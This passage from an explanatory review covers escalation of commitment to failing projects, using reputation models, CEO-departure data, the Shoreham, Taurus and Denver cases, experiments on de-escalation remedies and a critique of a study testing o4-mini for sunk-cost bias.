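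The timing of bad news also matters. *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2016) models a manager whose project is either good or bad and who cares about what the market thinks of it. The market sees only whether she continues. A lender, for example, learns mainly from bad news such as a default, so a loan looks better the longer it goes without one. As the manager continues, the market's opinion of the project rises, and quitting hurts her more. In this model, after a certain date she continues even when she knows the project will lose money.

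That date comes earlier when the market expects more of the project at the start, which suggests that banks should be more inclined to roll over bad loans in good times. Halac and Kremer mention Japan in the early 1990s as a case of banks rolling over bad loans.

### When someone else bears the loss

In Kanodia and colleagues' model, the manager owns the firm, so she persists only if her reputation is worth more to her than the whole loss from persisting. Most managers spend an employer's money, which creates an agency problem, a conflict between the manager's interests and the organization's.

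Stopping the billing system is worth $15 million more to the company than finishing it. Suppose the manager's bonus gives her 2% of whatever she saves the company, so she would gain $0.3 million by recommending a stop. If the stop would damage her reputation by an amount worth $1 million to her, through a lost promotion or a lower salary in her next job, she is $0.7 million better off recommending that the company finish the system, even though the company loses $15 million. With a 2% share, stopping would be in her interest only if it saved the company more than $50 million.

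The company could change her mind by paying her $0.8 million to stop, which would leave her $0.1 million ahead and save the company a great deal of money. The payment would not tempt her to stop a good project if stopping it would also do $1 million of damage to her reputation. But it might encourage managers to propose weak projects to collect the payment later. The company would also have to guess how much each manager stood to lose, and managers would have an incentive to exaggerate.

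Besides her reputation, a manager whose project fails may lose her staff, budget or job, even if everyone agrees that the failure was nobody's fault. The company can overrule her if it knows that the project is failing, so the problem is worst when it depends on her for that information or has left the decision to her.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from departing chief executives

In experiments, Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009, *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*) found that private information played a key role in determining when people escalated. They argue that organizations can therefore reduce escalation by changing who knows what or how people are paid. Two of the three had also worked on the original theory, so replications by other teams would make the finding more convincing. Laboratory experiments can also only roughly reproduce the conditions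 of a career.

Chulkov and Barron (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*, looked for a similar pattern in real companies. They extended the reputation model to let a chief executive leave. If she learns before anyone else that an investment has failed, she can stop it and accept the damage to her reputation, or keep it going and leave before the outcome becomes public. New employers would find it hard to tell her from executives who leave for ordinary reasons, and her old firm could no longer penalize her. If this happens often, unplanned departures should come before news of failed investments.

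Chulkov and Barron studied 3,061 listed American firms over about 25 years and identified 3,596 chief executive departures. They counted 2,015 as planned, because the executive had moved to another position in the firm or retired at 60 or later. Another 127 were due to illness or death. The remaining 1,454 were unplanned and consisted of 886 early retirements, 370 resignations and 198 firings.

In the fiscal year of an unplanned departure, a firm's return on assets relative to its industry was about 4.3 percentage points lower than otherwise. Firms were also more likely to report newly discontinued operations that year, meaning parts of the business they were closing or selling. There was no significant link for planned departures or for departures due to illness or death. After controlling for lasting differences between firms, a year of poor results did not make a departure the following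 year significantly more likely.

This fits the theory, but the timing is less clear than it seems. Chulkov and Barron treat a departure as coming before the bad news if it happened before the firm published that year's annual results. Directors see a firm's accounts long before then, and listed American firms also publish quarterly figures, so the board may have pushed the executive out because of a failure it already knew about. An early retirement may really have been a firing. A new chief executive also has a reason to close weak operations quickly, while people will still blame the predecessor, whether or not the predecessor was hiding anything.

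Chulkov and Barron acknowledge that they could not observe why each executive left and that there are other possible explanations, such as market changes that made good investments unsuitable. They also found that 13.2% of chief executives who resigned later held a top position at another firm in the sample, compared with 3.8% of those who were fired. Many of those who resigned found work within two years, and their pay was 86% higher at the new firm. These results would be expected if the executives had left with their reputations intact, but also if rival firms had hired away good executives. Only 185 executives of all kinds reappeared in the sample, too few to show which explanation is right.

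### Which explanation fits, and what to do about it

New managers often end projects that their predecessors kept going, but this is weak evidence of why the predecessors persisted. A successor has no earlier decision to justify, no reputation tied to the project and perhaps no bonus that depends on it, so any of these differences could explain the change. Other observations distinguish better between these explanations.

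| Explanation | The persistence should end when | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | someone who did not make the first choice decides | a different decision maker |
| Option value | a trial has answered the question | pay for the trial, but fix in advance the result that ends the project |
| Reputation | everyone sees the results that the manager sees | independent measurement, open to all who will judge her |
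| Agency problem | the manager no longer gains by continuing | different pay, a secure next job, or someone else's decision |

Staw's students had no private information about the two divisions, and their choices could not affect their careers. Kanodia and colleagues would expect no escalation under those conditions. Staw's original result is therefore evidence for self-justification, to the extent that it holds up. The reputation models would predict the failure to reproduce it in Poland, but that failure doesn't show that the models are right about managers.

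Departures due to illness or death offer another test of self-justification, because these executives did not time their exits to protect their reputations. If self-justification had kept failing operations open, their successors should still close them. Chulkov and Barron found no significant increase in closures after these departures, but firms newly report discontinued operations in only about 6% of all years. At that rate, one would expect about seven such reports among the 127 departures, so even a substantial increase could easily have gone undetected.

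The reputation models do not easily explain why people often continue with projects whose troubles are public. A manager who persists to hide a failure has little reason to go on once everybody knows about it. Kanodia and colleagues suggest that documented cases of escalation should come only from people shielded from the effects on their reputation, for example because the researcher promised anonymity or the data came out long afterwards. That makes the theory hard to test, because researchers are least likely to find the managers with the strongest motive to hide a mistake.

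The wrong remedy can be expensive. A company that stops the billing system immediately because it believes its managers are biased gives up the $4.75 million that the trial would have added. Replacing a manager who is running a useful trial may lose the person who understands it best. Training her to recognize her biases won't help if she is persisting to protect a $1 million reputation, because she has already worked out what is best for her. If executives escape the consequences by leaving, a bonus the firm can reclaim after they leave would be more useful than one it can only reduce while they stay.

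Kanodia and colleagues consider addressing the reputation problem by having employers promise to ignore what stopping a project reveals about its manager. This would remove her reason to persist, but they doubt that any employer would keep the promise for long. Independent measurement doesn't require such a promise. If internal auditors run the test on 10,000 accounts and the board sees the result, the manager can't hide a failure by continuing, so stopping does no further harm to her reputation. But the test result may now harm her reputation, so she has a reason to delay the test or ask for an easier one.

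Halac and Kremer found that perfect public information about a project's quality removes the distortion, but that a sufficiently imprecise signal released at the start can increase it when the manager learns from bad news. An encouraging signal raises the market's expectations, which makes quitting later more damaging for her. A discouraging signal makes quitting less damaging, but this does not make up for the harm. They found that imprecise signals do not pose this danger when the manager learns from good news, like an inventor waiting for a breakthrough. A lender that publishes a vague but favorable rating of a new loan may therefore make it harder for its own staff to admit later that the loan has failed.

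## How organizations lock themselves into a project

Some projects outlast several managers and years of public bad news. The models above don't explain this, because in them a manager decides alone, so the project should stop when that manager leaves or when everyone sees the results. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross therefore looked at the organization as well as the person who decides. In their account, the reasons to continue come first from the project itself, and then from psychological, social and organizational forces in turn. Rice traces the model from a three-phase version in 1986, based on the Expo 86 world's fair in Vancouver, to a four-phase version in 1987 and revisions in 1989 and 1993.

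### The four forces

An organization starts a project because it expects a good return, and at first it continues for the same reason. Later, it can also continue to avoid closing costs, such as contractor penalties, severance pay or site clearance, which arise only if it stops. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that managers' perception of these costs may be crucial when they decide whether to commit more money.

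In the rational test, closing costs reduce the salvage value and can make it negative. Suppose that if the company canceled the billing system, it would owe its contractors $20 million and could sell the equipment for $5 million. Canceling would lose $15 million, while finishing would lose $10 million on average, so the company should finish. Closing costs are therefore a legitimate reason to continue, but the organization often creates them itself. A sponsor who wants to protect a project can sign long contracts early to make it more expensive to cancel.

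When results turn doubtful, psychological forces such as self-justification and hope become more important. People also start to question the bad news. Staw and Ross observed that when facts contradict people's opinions, they look for reasons to discredit the source, according to *Escalation theory*, TheorizeIt's online summary of the research. For example, a manager might respond to a failed test by criticizing the testers.

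Social forces come from the people watching a project. MIT Sloan Management Review quotes Staw and Ross on "the desire not to lose face or credibility with others", and the reputation models describe what losing it can do to a career. Public promises make canceling harder. If a chief executive has told shareholders when the billing system will start and it is then canceled, she must explain both a failed system and a broken promise.

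Eventually the project becomes part of the organization. It has a department and a budget, suppliers have hired staff for it, customers have changed their systems to fit it, and politicians have defended it. These groups can want the project to continue even if they doubt it will succeed. If it stops, for example, the supplier loses a contract and the department loses jobs.

If the forces do arrive in this order, a kill criterion should have an early deadline. Better figures may be enough to stop a project that only a forecast supports. Once suppliers, staff and politicians depend on the project, stopping it also means compensating or overruling them. Sleesman and colleagues sorted the causes of escalation into the same four groups for their meta-analysis, but single-session experiments can't show the order in which the causes arise. Researchers have to follow a project for years to see that.

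### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied a nuclear power plant that the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a New York utility, announced in 1966. LILCO estimated the cost at $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and LILCO then abandoned the plant without ever putting it into operation. American consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The original estimate is uncertain. The Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), the state body that took over the plant, gives it as $65 million, while Mazza (1980), reporting for the *Daily News*, gave it as $261 million.

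LILCO had first planned to finish the plant in 1977. That year it said the plant would be ready in 1980, and the cost estimate had passed $1 billion, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. The company was also asking regulators to let it charge customers more to pay for construction. At this stage LILCO could still justify continuing on the project's own merits, since it expected a working plant in three years.

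In March 1979 the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, turned many people against nuclear power. A year later LILCO raised the estimate for its own plant by another $600 million, to $2.2 billion. Mazza reported that the state's Public Service Commission wanted to investigate possible mismanagement and would make the company, instead of its customers, pay for any imprudent spending. How much of the cost had been imprudent was still being litigated in 1987, according to a court ruling published on Leagle. LILCO therefore had money at stake as well as its reputation, and abandoning the plant would probably have strengthened the case that the spending was imprudent.

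Meanwhile Suffolk County, where the plant stood, stopped planning for a nuclear emergency because it concluded that no local plan would protect its residents. All but one of its 18 legislators came to oppose the plant, according to South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project*. The exception, Lou Howard, argued that a growing population needed a large power plant, and he did not want to throw away the hundreds of millions already invested. His first reason could be sound because it concerns future needs, but the second is an example of the sunk cost effect.

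LILCO continued the project under William Catacosinos, who became chairman in 1984, even after the plant's emergency generators broke down. He had not made the 1966 decision, so a wish to justify it can't easily explain why he continued. The company's position explains it better, because any chairman who stopped would have had to face its regulators with billions of dollars spent and no electricity to show for it.

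Pressure from outside LILCO ended the Shoreham project. Hurricane Gloria left parts of Long Island without power for up to two weeks in 1985, while Catacosinos stayed on vacation in Italy. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later chaired LIPA, told Long Island Press that the episode was the final blow to the company's standing, after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. A 1986 state law created LIPA and gave it the power to buy LILCO's shares or assets and close the plant, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*. In February 1989 LILCO agreed to hand the plant over for closure. New York's highest court later upheld the settlement, in an opinion available on Leagle.

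Two months after the settlement, the plant received its license to run at full power. The federal judge Stephen Williams wrote that it was "all dressed up with no place to go". LILCO's managers had been right that they could finish the plant but wrong about whether the public would let them run it. Neither reactor tests nor a kill criterion based only on construction could have revealed that mistake.

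Ross and Staw concluded that Shoreham supported a model in which the forces behind escalation change over time. But they had already published versions of the model, and events over 23 years can fit more than one sequence. For example, customers were already paying for construction while the project still looked promising.

Their main addition after Shoreham was a theory of how such episodes end. One way out they describe is deinstitutionalization, which MIT Sloan Management Review explains as removing a project "from the core of the firm", either by moving it physically or by stressing that it is peripheral. If a project has become part of the organization's identity, new cost estimates may not be enough to end it. Managers may first have to persuade people that the organization can do without it.

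### How the London Stock Exchange stopped Taurus

The London Stock Exchange itself decided to stop its Taurus project, which was meant to substitute electronic records for the paper that changed hands after every share sale. Drummond (1998) reconstructed the project's history in *Riding a tiger* from interviews, documents and press reports. She found that the original idea was simple enough to build in six months with existing technology. But banks, brokers and company registrars all wanted something different, and the Exchange combined 17 designs into one.

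The first attempt began in 1986 with an estimate of £6 million. By autumn 1988 the estimate was £60 million, and the Exchange dropped the project in March 1989. It revived Taurus later that year with a new design and an estimate of £50 million. The launch date then moved as follows.

| Date of the estimate | Expected launch | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1989 | October 1991 | 22 months |
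| January 1991 | April 1992 | 15 months |
| May 1991 | May 1992 | 12 months |
| October 1991 | May 1993 | 19 months |
| December 1992 | End of 1995 | 36 months |

After three years of work, Taurus was further from launch than when it started. The last estimate came from an outside firm, Andersen Consulting, while the Exchange still officially expected to launch in May 1993. A member of the project's monitoring group told Drummond that the technical team reported progress every month but was no nearer finishing, because "the end keeps moving".

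By mid-1991 Taurus had spent its whole budget and was 100% behind schedule. The Exchange asked the consultants Coopers & Lybrand to review it, and they judged the system feasible but not before April 1993. Drummond points out that the review covered how much more time and money Taurus needed, when the Exchange should have asked what it was doing and why. Coopers was also a poor choice of reviewer because one of its partners was already overseeing the project full time. The board approved more funding, and the expected cost rose to between £80 million and £90 million.

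Taurus does not fit the order of the stages well, because the organizational forces were strong before the bad results arrived. The securities industry and the Bank of England supported it, and its design was a compromise between the firms that would use it. Those firms later spent an estimated £400 million preparing their own systems, which gave them another reason to want Taurus finished.

Peter Rawlins, like Catacosinos, continued a project that others had begun. When he became the Exchange's chief executive in November 1989, most of the choices about Taurus had already been made. He later said he had doubted it from the start but people told him to leave it alone, and for almost three years he did. He changed course only in 1992, when press criticism was growing and he learned that modifying a purchased software package had cost £14 million with the work half done. The original estimate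 was £1 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, or £4 million, according to Drummond.

Rawlins refused the project manager's request for 18 more consultants and hired Andersen to examine the system. In December Andersen reported that Taurus was "not designed, let alone built" and needed three more years. Rawlins decided to cancel it, but he expected the board to dismiss the findings as a sign that he had lost his nerve, so he asked Coopers for a second opinion. In February Coopers said the work would take at least 15 months, plus another year of testing.

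He also prepared an alternative, since the board was unlikely to stop Taurus without a replacement. The Exchange would keep its existing system while it built a simpler one, later called Crest. He then privately warned the chairman, trusted board members and the Bank of England, and told the board that he would take the blame. On March 11, 1993, he made his case to the board, the Exchange canceled Taurus, and he resigned.

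The Exchange had spent more than £80 million and could salvage nothing. About 360 people lost their jobs, including Rawlins. The industry later gained much of the benefit without Taurus, cutting the time allowed for settling a share sale from three weeks to five days while still using paper.

This account of the exit depends heavily on Rawlins's recollections, which Drummond collected and MIT Sloan Management Review drew on. Rawlins had a reason to present his resignation as a sacrifice, and he says he had been planning to leave at the end of 1993 anyway. A member of the monitoring group told Drummond that the group decided to act when testing slipped again in early 1993, three days before the cancellation. Both accounts may be true, but they differ on who ended Taurus.

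### A cheaper exit in Denver

Denver's mayor, Wellington Webb, got out of a similar commitment without losing his job. In 1992 the city gave BAE Automated Systems a $175.6 million contract for a computerized baggage system at its new airport. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags, and they saw clothes lying in piles under the tracks. Webb at first said the airport would not open until the system worked. But each day of delay cost the city about $1 million, and he eventually focused on opening the airport instead of repairing the system.

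*De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides Denver's exit from its automated baggage system into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the earlier decision, looking for an alternative, and carrying out the exit. City officials blamed BAE and described the manual replacement as a temporary backup, which allowed them to stop without admitting that the original decision had been wrong. United Airlines objected, and the settlement let it keep a reduced automated system for its own concourse.

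Outside evidence helped in both London and Denver, but it isn't enough by itself. In January 1997 an independent firm told California that the problems with its child-support system could probably never be solved. The state's chief information officer didn't cancel the system until ten months later, and its final cost may have reached $345 million.

### The limits of case evidence

Researchers chose most of these cases because they had gone badly, which makes it hard to tell what caused the failures. Suppose 100 projects run badly late, 40 recover and 60 fail, and three-quarters of each group have political backers. A researcher who studies only the failures will find that 45 of the 60 had backers and may conclude that political support keeps bad projects alive, even though it was just as common among the projects that recovered.

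Some projects that look hopeless do recover. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, note that the outcome of a troubled project often depends on how well managers redirect it. In 1994, Denver's new airport was behind schedule and its baggage system scattered clothes on the floor. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and nearly $2 billion over budget, and is still in use. If it had never opened, people might now cite it, like Shoreham, as an example of escalation. Zulkey (2023), in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, uses the airport to introduce research arguing that such persistence can make sense.

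Knowing the outcome also affects what witnesses remember. After Taurus was cancelled, many people said they had always doubted it, though few had said so in public at the time. Staw (1981) asked whether observers call a decision escalation only because it turned out badly. MIT Sloan Management Review cites a survey in which information systems auditors judged that 30% to 40% of IT projects escalate to some degree, but the figure depends on what they counted as escalation.

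A better test would follow every project that showed the same warning sign, such as running a year late, whether managers stopped it, it recovered or it failed. Researchers could then see whether closing costs, public promises and political backers were more common among the failures, and how many sound projects a rule based on that warning sign would have stopped.

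## Experiments on reducing escalation

Case histories rarely show which remedy ended a project. Peter Rawlins took several steps to end the Exchange's Taurus project, and nobody can say which were necessary. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same failing project and randomly assign the remedies. They have studied the causes of escalation far more often than the remedies, and two of the main comparisons produced conflicting results about the remedy that most resembles a kill criterion.

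### Six remedies side by side

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six remedies. The participants made an investment, learned that it had gone badly and then decided how much more money to commit. Each remedy was an instruction or a message that led people to do one of the following:

- write out the advantages and disadvantages of every option before deciding
- set minimum targets, and change the policy if the results fall short of them
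- worry less about having to justify the first decision
- see their decisions as a reliable sign of their ability
- expect an evaluation of how well they made the decision
- expect an evaluation of how well the first investment turned out

Three of these methods reduced new spending the most: having people set minimum targets, making failure seem less threatening, and leading people to expect an evaluation of how they had decided.

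Listing advantages and disadvantages was not among the most effective remedies, perhaps because people who want to continue will find more advantages in continuing. Simonson and Staw suggested that a general instruction to think carefully is not enough, and that people may need help focusing on the right part of a decision.

People who expected to be evaluated on the outcome committed more money. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, take this as support for self-justification, but it could also be a sensible response to the incentive. If an investment has already failed and the evaluator will look only at how it ends, putting in more money is the only way left to get a good evaluation, so even a manager with no need to defend her own judgment might do it.

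If the company judges the manager of the billing system by whether the system works, she can succeed only by finishing it. If it judges her by whether she ran the test on time, reported the result accurately and compared the remaining cost with the remaining benefit, she can also succeed by stopping. But a career lasts longer than an experiment, and Kanodia and colleagues doubted that employers would keep a promise to ignore what stopping reveals about a manager. A promise to judge only her process would require the company to ignore that same information.

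A minimum target is a simple kill criterion, with a measurement, a threshold and a rough idea of what happens if the project misses the target, but no outside judge. If it worked just as well for experienced managers, a company could ask each project leader to write one and would need to do little else.

### Who writes the stopping rule

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) got a less encouraging result from senior executives. In the experiments in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, executives decided whether to continue with a new product after its launch had failed, and they showed a strong bias toward keeping it. The researchers then tried five remedies. Two gave executives better information, by stressing the uncertainty and the possible bad outcomes or by pointing out other uses for the money. Two others asked executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule, which is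 a kill criterion stated as a measurement and a number. Some executives wrote their own rule, and others accepted one that somebody else had set. The fifth brought in a new person to decide whether to stop or continue.

Rules that the executives had written themselves did little to reduce escalation, and neither kind of extra information helped much. Rules from an outside source worked much better, and a new decision maker worked marginally better still.

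One likely reason for the disagreement with Simonson and Staw is that a good stopping rule is hard to write for a complicated business. Suppose a manager is launching a new drink and expects to sell 100,000 cases in the first year. The company would do better to stop if first-year sales are below 60,000, but she doesn't know this figure. She believes slow starters usually pick up, so she sets her limit at 40,000. The drink sells 50,000 cases and she continues, which escalates her commitment even though she has followed her rule.

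Someone without a stake in the drink could look at the company's earlier launches. If only 3 of the 20 products that sold fewer than 60,000 cases ever made a profit, that person would probably set a limit near 60,000. The manager could look at the same record, but she is likely to think her own product is an exception. Her optimism may be why the company launched the drink, and it also affects the criterion she writes. Writing the criterion early therefore protects her against the wish to recover a loss, but does little to correct her initial optimism.

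A manager could also write a sensible rule and then refuse to follow it. Suppose she had agreed to drop a drink if it sold fewer than 60,000 cases. When it sells only 50,000, she can blame a wet summer or a late delivery and say the rule wasn't meant for such a year. Boulding and colleagues found that managers distorted the information they received to justify carrying on. Having an outsider set the minimum corrects one that is too low, but it doesn't prevent excuses unless the outsider also decides which ones count.

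Announcing a spending limit publicly may make people less likely to find excuses for exceeding it. *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012) cites earlier research suggesting that people are less willing to escalate if they have publicly announced such a limit. People who publicly promise to finish a project find it harder to cancel, and the same pressure to keep their word pushes them to stop at a limit they have announced.

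Pala and colleagues object that fixing a stopping condition in advance makes it harder to diagnose what has gone wrong. If a drink sold badly because of a strike at the bottling plant, a strict rule would end a good product. The company could list such exceptions when it writes the rule, or let someone other than the manager grant them. Either would make the decision slower or less certain, but both are better than leaving the diagnosis to the manager, who most wants a favorable one.

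### Better information and assigned critics

Earlier work gave more reason to think that information alone could reduce escalation. In *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, Northcraft and Neale (1986) argued that people often ignore opportunity costs (the benefits they give up by not using the money elsewhere), so after a setback they see only a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that could end in a larger loss or none. When the experimenters made the opportunity costs more explicit, people's decisions came closer to the best choice under a cost-benefit calculation.

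In the billing example, the manager compares a certain loss with a one-in-five chance of success. If she learns that the same $30 million would buy a warehouse worth $36 million to the company, she has to compare that $36 million with the $20 million the system would yield on average. This makes it harder to stay hopeful about the system, but she can still argue that the warehouse estimate is too high or the system's too low. That may be what went wrong with the executives, who had strong reason to question an unwelcome figure.

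Pala and colleagues tested the effect of information with 168 students, who played directors of a supermarket chain. The students wrote a short paragraph in favor of a discounting strategy and said how much they would invest in it, up to €1 million, with an average of about €759,000. They then learned that the strategy was doing badly. Some students got no further information, some got a list of factors the company should monitor, and some got a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how such factors affect one another.

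After the bad news, students without an aid invested €624,000 on average, those with the list €489,000 and those with the diagram €433,000. The difference between the list and the diagram was small enough to be due to chance, so the list may account for most of the reduction. The results cover only 116 of the 168 students, and the overall difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Both aids were also presented as the company's own research right after the bad news, so students may have taken them as a hint that the strategy was wrong.

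Another approach is devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk proposed it in 1988 to make decision makers question their assumptions, but according to Pala and colleagues, experiments gave it only marginal support. People can easily ignore a critic they know is playing a part. Pre-mortems avoid this by having the whole team explain an imagined failure before there is a real one to defend.

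### A new decision maker in a working company

Barry Staw and Jerry Ross recommended changing the decision maker partway through a project, based mainly on experiments with students. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The firm's management helped write the scenario, so its situation and wording were familiar to the participants.

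Each participant played the general manager of a division that was trying to win a $1 million sale. The firm had authorized $100,000 for demonstrations and support staff and had spent $60,000, but the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. On average, that would bring in $20,000, so stopping was better by $20,000.

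Half the participants read that they had authorized the money, and half read that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision had shown good judgment, and others read that it had shown poor judgment and might be seen as a disaster. Participants chose whether to continue and gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000.

| Who had authorized the money | Judgment on that decision | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance |
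|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | good | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The participant | poor | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor | good | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor | poor | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Overall, 50% of the managers who had authorized the money chose to continue, compared with 45% of those who had inherited the decision. A five-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from new managers continuing about 20 points less often than the original ones to continuing 10 points more often.

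The last column gives a better reason to change the decision maker. Spending $40,000 for a chance of recovering $100,000 is worthwhile if that chance is above 40%. Participants who had inherited the decision required a chance of almost exactly 40% on average, whatever they read about their predecessor's judgment. Those who had authorized the money themselves accepted too low a chance after praise and required too high a chance after blame. Individual answers varied widely, so the match with 40% may be partly luck, but the results suggest that a new manager's advantage is being less influenced by the organization's praise or blame for the original decision.

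Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a company should keep the original managers and describe disappointing results to them in harsh terms. This advice is risky because, in a real company, a manager who expects blame has a reason to report bad news late. That risk was absent from the scenario, where everyone already knew the sale was in trouble. The case for continuing may also have been stronger than the scenario suggested. A manager who thought the $1 million sale would be worth more than $200,000 to the firm, after the cost of supplying it, would have been right to spend the $40,000.

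Some of the lenders that McNamara and colleagues studied avoided downgrades that would have brought closer supervision. A rule that hands every downgraded loan to a new lender would give the first lender the same reason to keep the rating high. The bank could avoid this by reassigning loans after an event the lender doesn't control, such as a missed payment. In the engineering firm, the researchers decided who was new to the project, so nobody could prevent the change.

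### Praise that helps and praise that backfires

Praise for the original decision increased escalation in the engineering firm, but Simonson and Staw had found that making failure less threatening reduced it. The results may differ partly because of what people felt good about. In *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment*, Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues (2008) tested whether people who feel secure in their own worth have less need to defend a bad decision.

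They used Staw's story of the two divisions, with a $50 bonus for the best result in each group of 50 participants. Their second experiment had 56 students. Those who would choose a division themselves first ranked six kinds of values, such as religious, social and aesthetic ones, by personal importance. They then chose a division and learned that it had done badly. Before dividing the new $20 million, some filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked highest, and others about the value they had ranked lowest.

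On average, students who had thought about their most important value gave the failing division $8.6 million, those who had thought about their least important value gave it $12.6 million, and those who had inherited the failing choice gave it $10.2 million. Thinking for a few minutes about an important value, such as religion or art, reduced escalation at least as much as having no responsibility for the failure. But each group had only about 18 to 20 students, and effects from such small groups often shrink in larger replications.

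In a third experiment, 84 students chose a job candidate who then performed poorly. Students who were falsely praised for their creativity afterwards committed less to the employee, while those falsely praised for their decision-making skill committed more. Sivanathan and colleagues suggest that praise for an ability that a failure has called into question reminds people of the standard they missed.

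The praise in the engineering firm was of this second kind, since it concerned the judgment behind the failing sale. A company that wants to make stopping easier should therefore be careful with the common consolation that the original decision was a good one. Praise for her work in training new staff may make the manager of the billing system feel secure enough to let the project go, while praise for her judgment in approving the system may give her a reason to finish it. Neither message would change how stopping affects her career, so this remedy suits managers protecting their self-image better than those protecting their salary.

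### An AI model as the new decision maker

An AI model might seem a good replacement for a committed manager because it has no career to protect, can begin each review without memory of the last, and costs little to consult. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of human writing, would escalate. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies with o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

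The first study repeated Staw's experiment 2,000 times. After a failure, the model gave the failing division $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. It therefore gave slightly less when the failure was its own, the reverse of what Staw found. It never gave more than $8 million to a failing division it had chosen. After a success, it gave the successful division about $14 million in both cases. The divisions' performance explained about 89% of the variation in what the model gave, compared with 1.6% in the Polish replication.

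Staw's scenario is a weak test of the model's judgment. The experiment is one of the most famous in the field, and the researchers kept its division names and its dates of 1967 and 1972. The model had probably learned from texts that describe the experiment and its lesson. It may also just have a habit of always favoring the stronger division, which would lead it to abandon a project that looks weak but that one more trial would show to be sound.

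The model then acted as an adviser to a vice president who had made the first investment. In 500 runs, it never supported his plan to put more money into a division that had failed. But it supported a move to the other division in only 12.6% of runs after a failure, compared with 85.8% after a success. A good adviser would do nearly the opposite. A mistake in how the researchers scored the answers is a more likely explanation than a model that prefers to take money away from successful divisions. Either way, the study provides little evidence about the quality of the model's advice.

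In 500 runs, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When one copy had the final say and the other only advised it, they escalated in 115 of 249 runs (46.2%). When the two were equals and had to decide together, they escalated in 249 of 251 (99.2%). Barkett and colleagues see this as a warning against assuming that several AI models will correct one another's mistakes.

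The warning may be right, but the study can't establish it, because the paper doesn't define what counted as escalation in these runs. If it meant giving the failing division more than half of the money, then a single model responsible for the failure never escalated in the first study, and the jump to 99.2% is very large. If it meant giving that division any money at all, the single model did so in most runs too. The results table doesn't settle the question, because its column for Consumer Products' average share of the money repeats the escalation rates. Those averages would imply an overall share of about 73%, but the table gives 48.7%.

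The experiment also had no comparison group. In every run, the models were responsible for a first investment that had failed. Perhaps two equal models settle on one division and give it nearly everything, whatever its history. Testing this would have required running the same conversation about an investment that had succeeded, and about one that somebody else had made.

In the last study, a single model played a vice president of finance who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model divided $50 million between this division and a rival that was gaining ground. Over 2,000 runs, it gave the declining division 69% on average.

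This character has an agency problem, and a model that plays him well would support the division even if that is bad for the firm. The study also had no version without the personal pressures, so it can't show how much they mattered. The 2,000 runs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all put one question to one model and many of the answers were identical. The quartiles in the paper show that at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly 64.61% to the division, and about a quarter gave exactly 83.60%.

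Newer research has not settled the matter. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sunk cost along with other biases, but on three models from 2024, all older than o4-mini. In a group that combines sunk cost with three other biases, a triggering phrase moved the models' answers by about 3 to 8 percentage points, and prompts meant to counter the biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%. This drop resembles Simonson and Staw's disappointing result for careful analysis, but it is not specific to sunk cost, and more recent models may behave differently.

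A company that wants an AI model to review a failing project can leave the sponsor's history and feelings out of the prompt and give the model only the remaining costs, the expected benefits and the salvage value. It can also submit the same figures twice, once with the past spending and once without. If the recommendation changes, the model is responding to sunk cost. The project's own team will often write the prompt, so somebody else should check what they have left out.

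### The remedies compared

Most of these studies measured different things, so their numbers can't be ranked against each other. The studies can still show where the evidence is consistent and where it depends on a single experiment.

| Remedy | Evidence | Size of the effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum target set by the decision maker | Simonson and Staw; Boulding and colleagues | among the best three of six remedies; little effect in the later study | investment task; senior executives and a failed product |
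| Stopping rule set by someone else | Boulding and colleagues | much better than a rule of one's own | senior executives |
| New decision maker | Boulding and colleagues; Dunegan and colleagues | marginally better than an outside rule; 45% continued, against 50% | senior executives; staff of an engineering firm |
| Evaluation of how people decide | Simonson and Staw | among the best three of six remedies | investment task |
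| Thinking about an important personal value | Sivanathan and colleagues | $8.6 million to the failing division, against $12.6 million | 56 students |
| Praise for the original decision | Dunegan and colleagues | more escalation: 68% continued, against 31% after blame | staff who had authorized the money |
| List of factors or causal diagram | Pala and colleagues | €489,000 or €433,000 invested, against €624,000 | 116 students |
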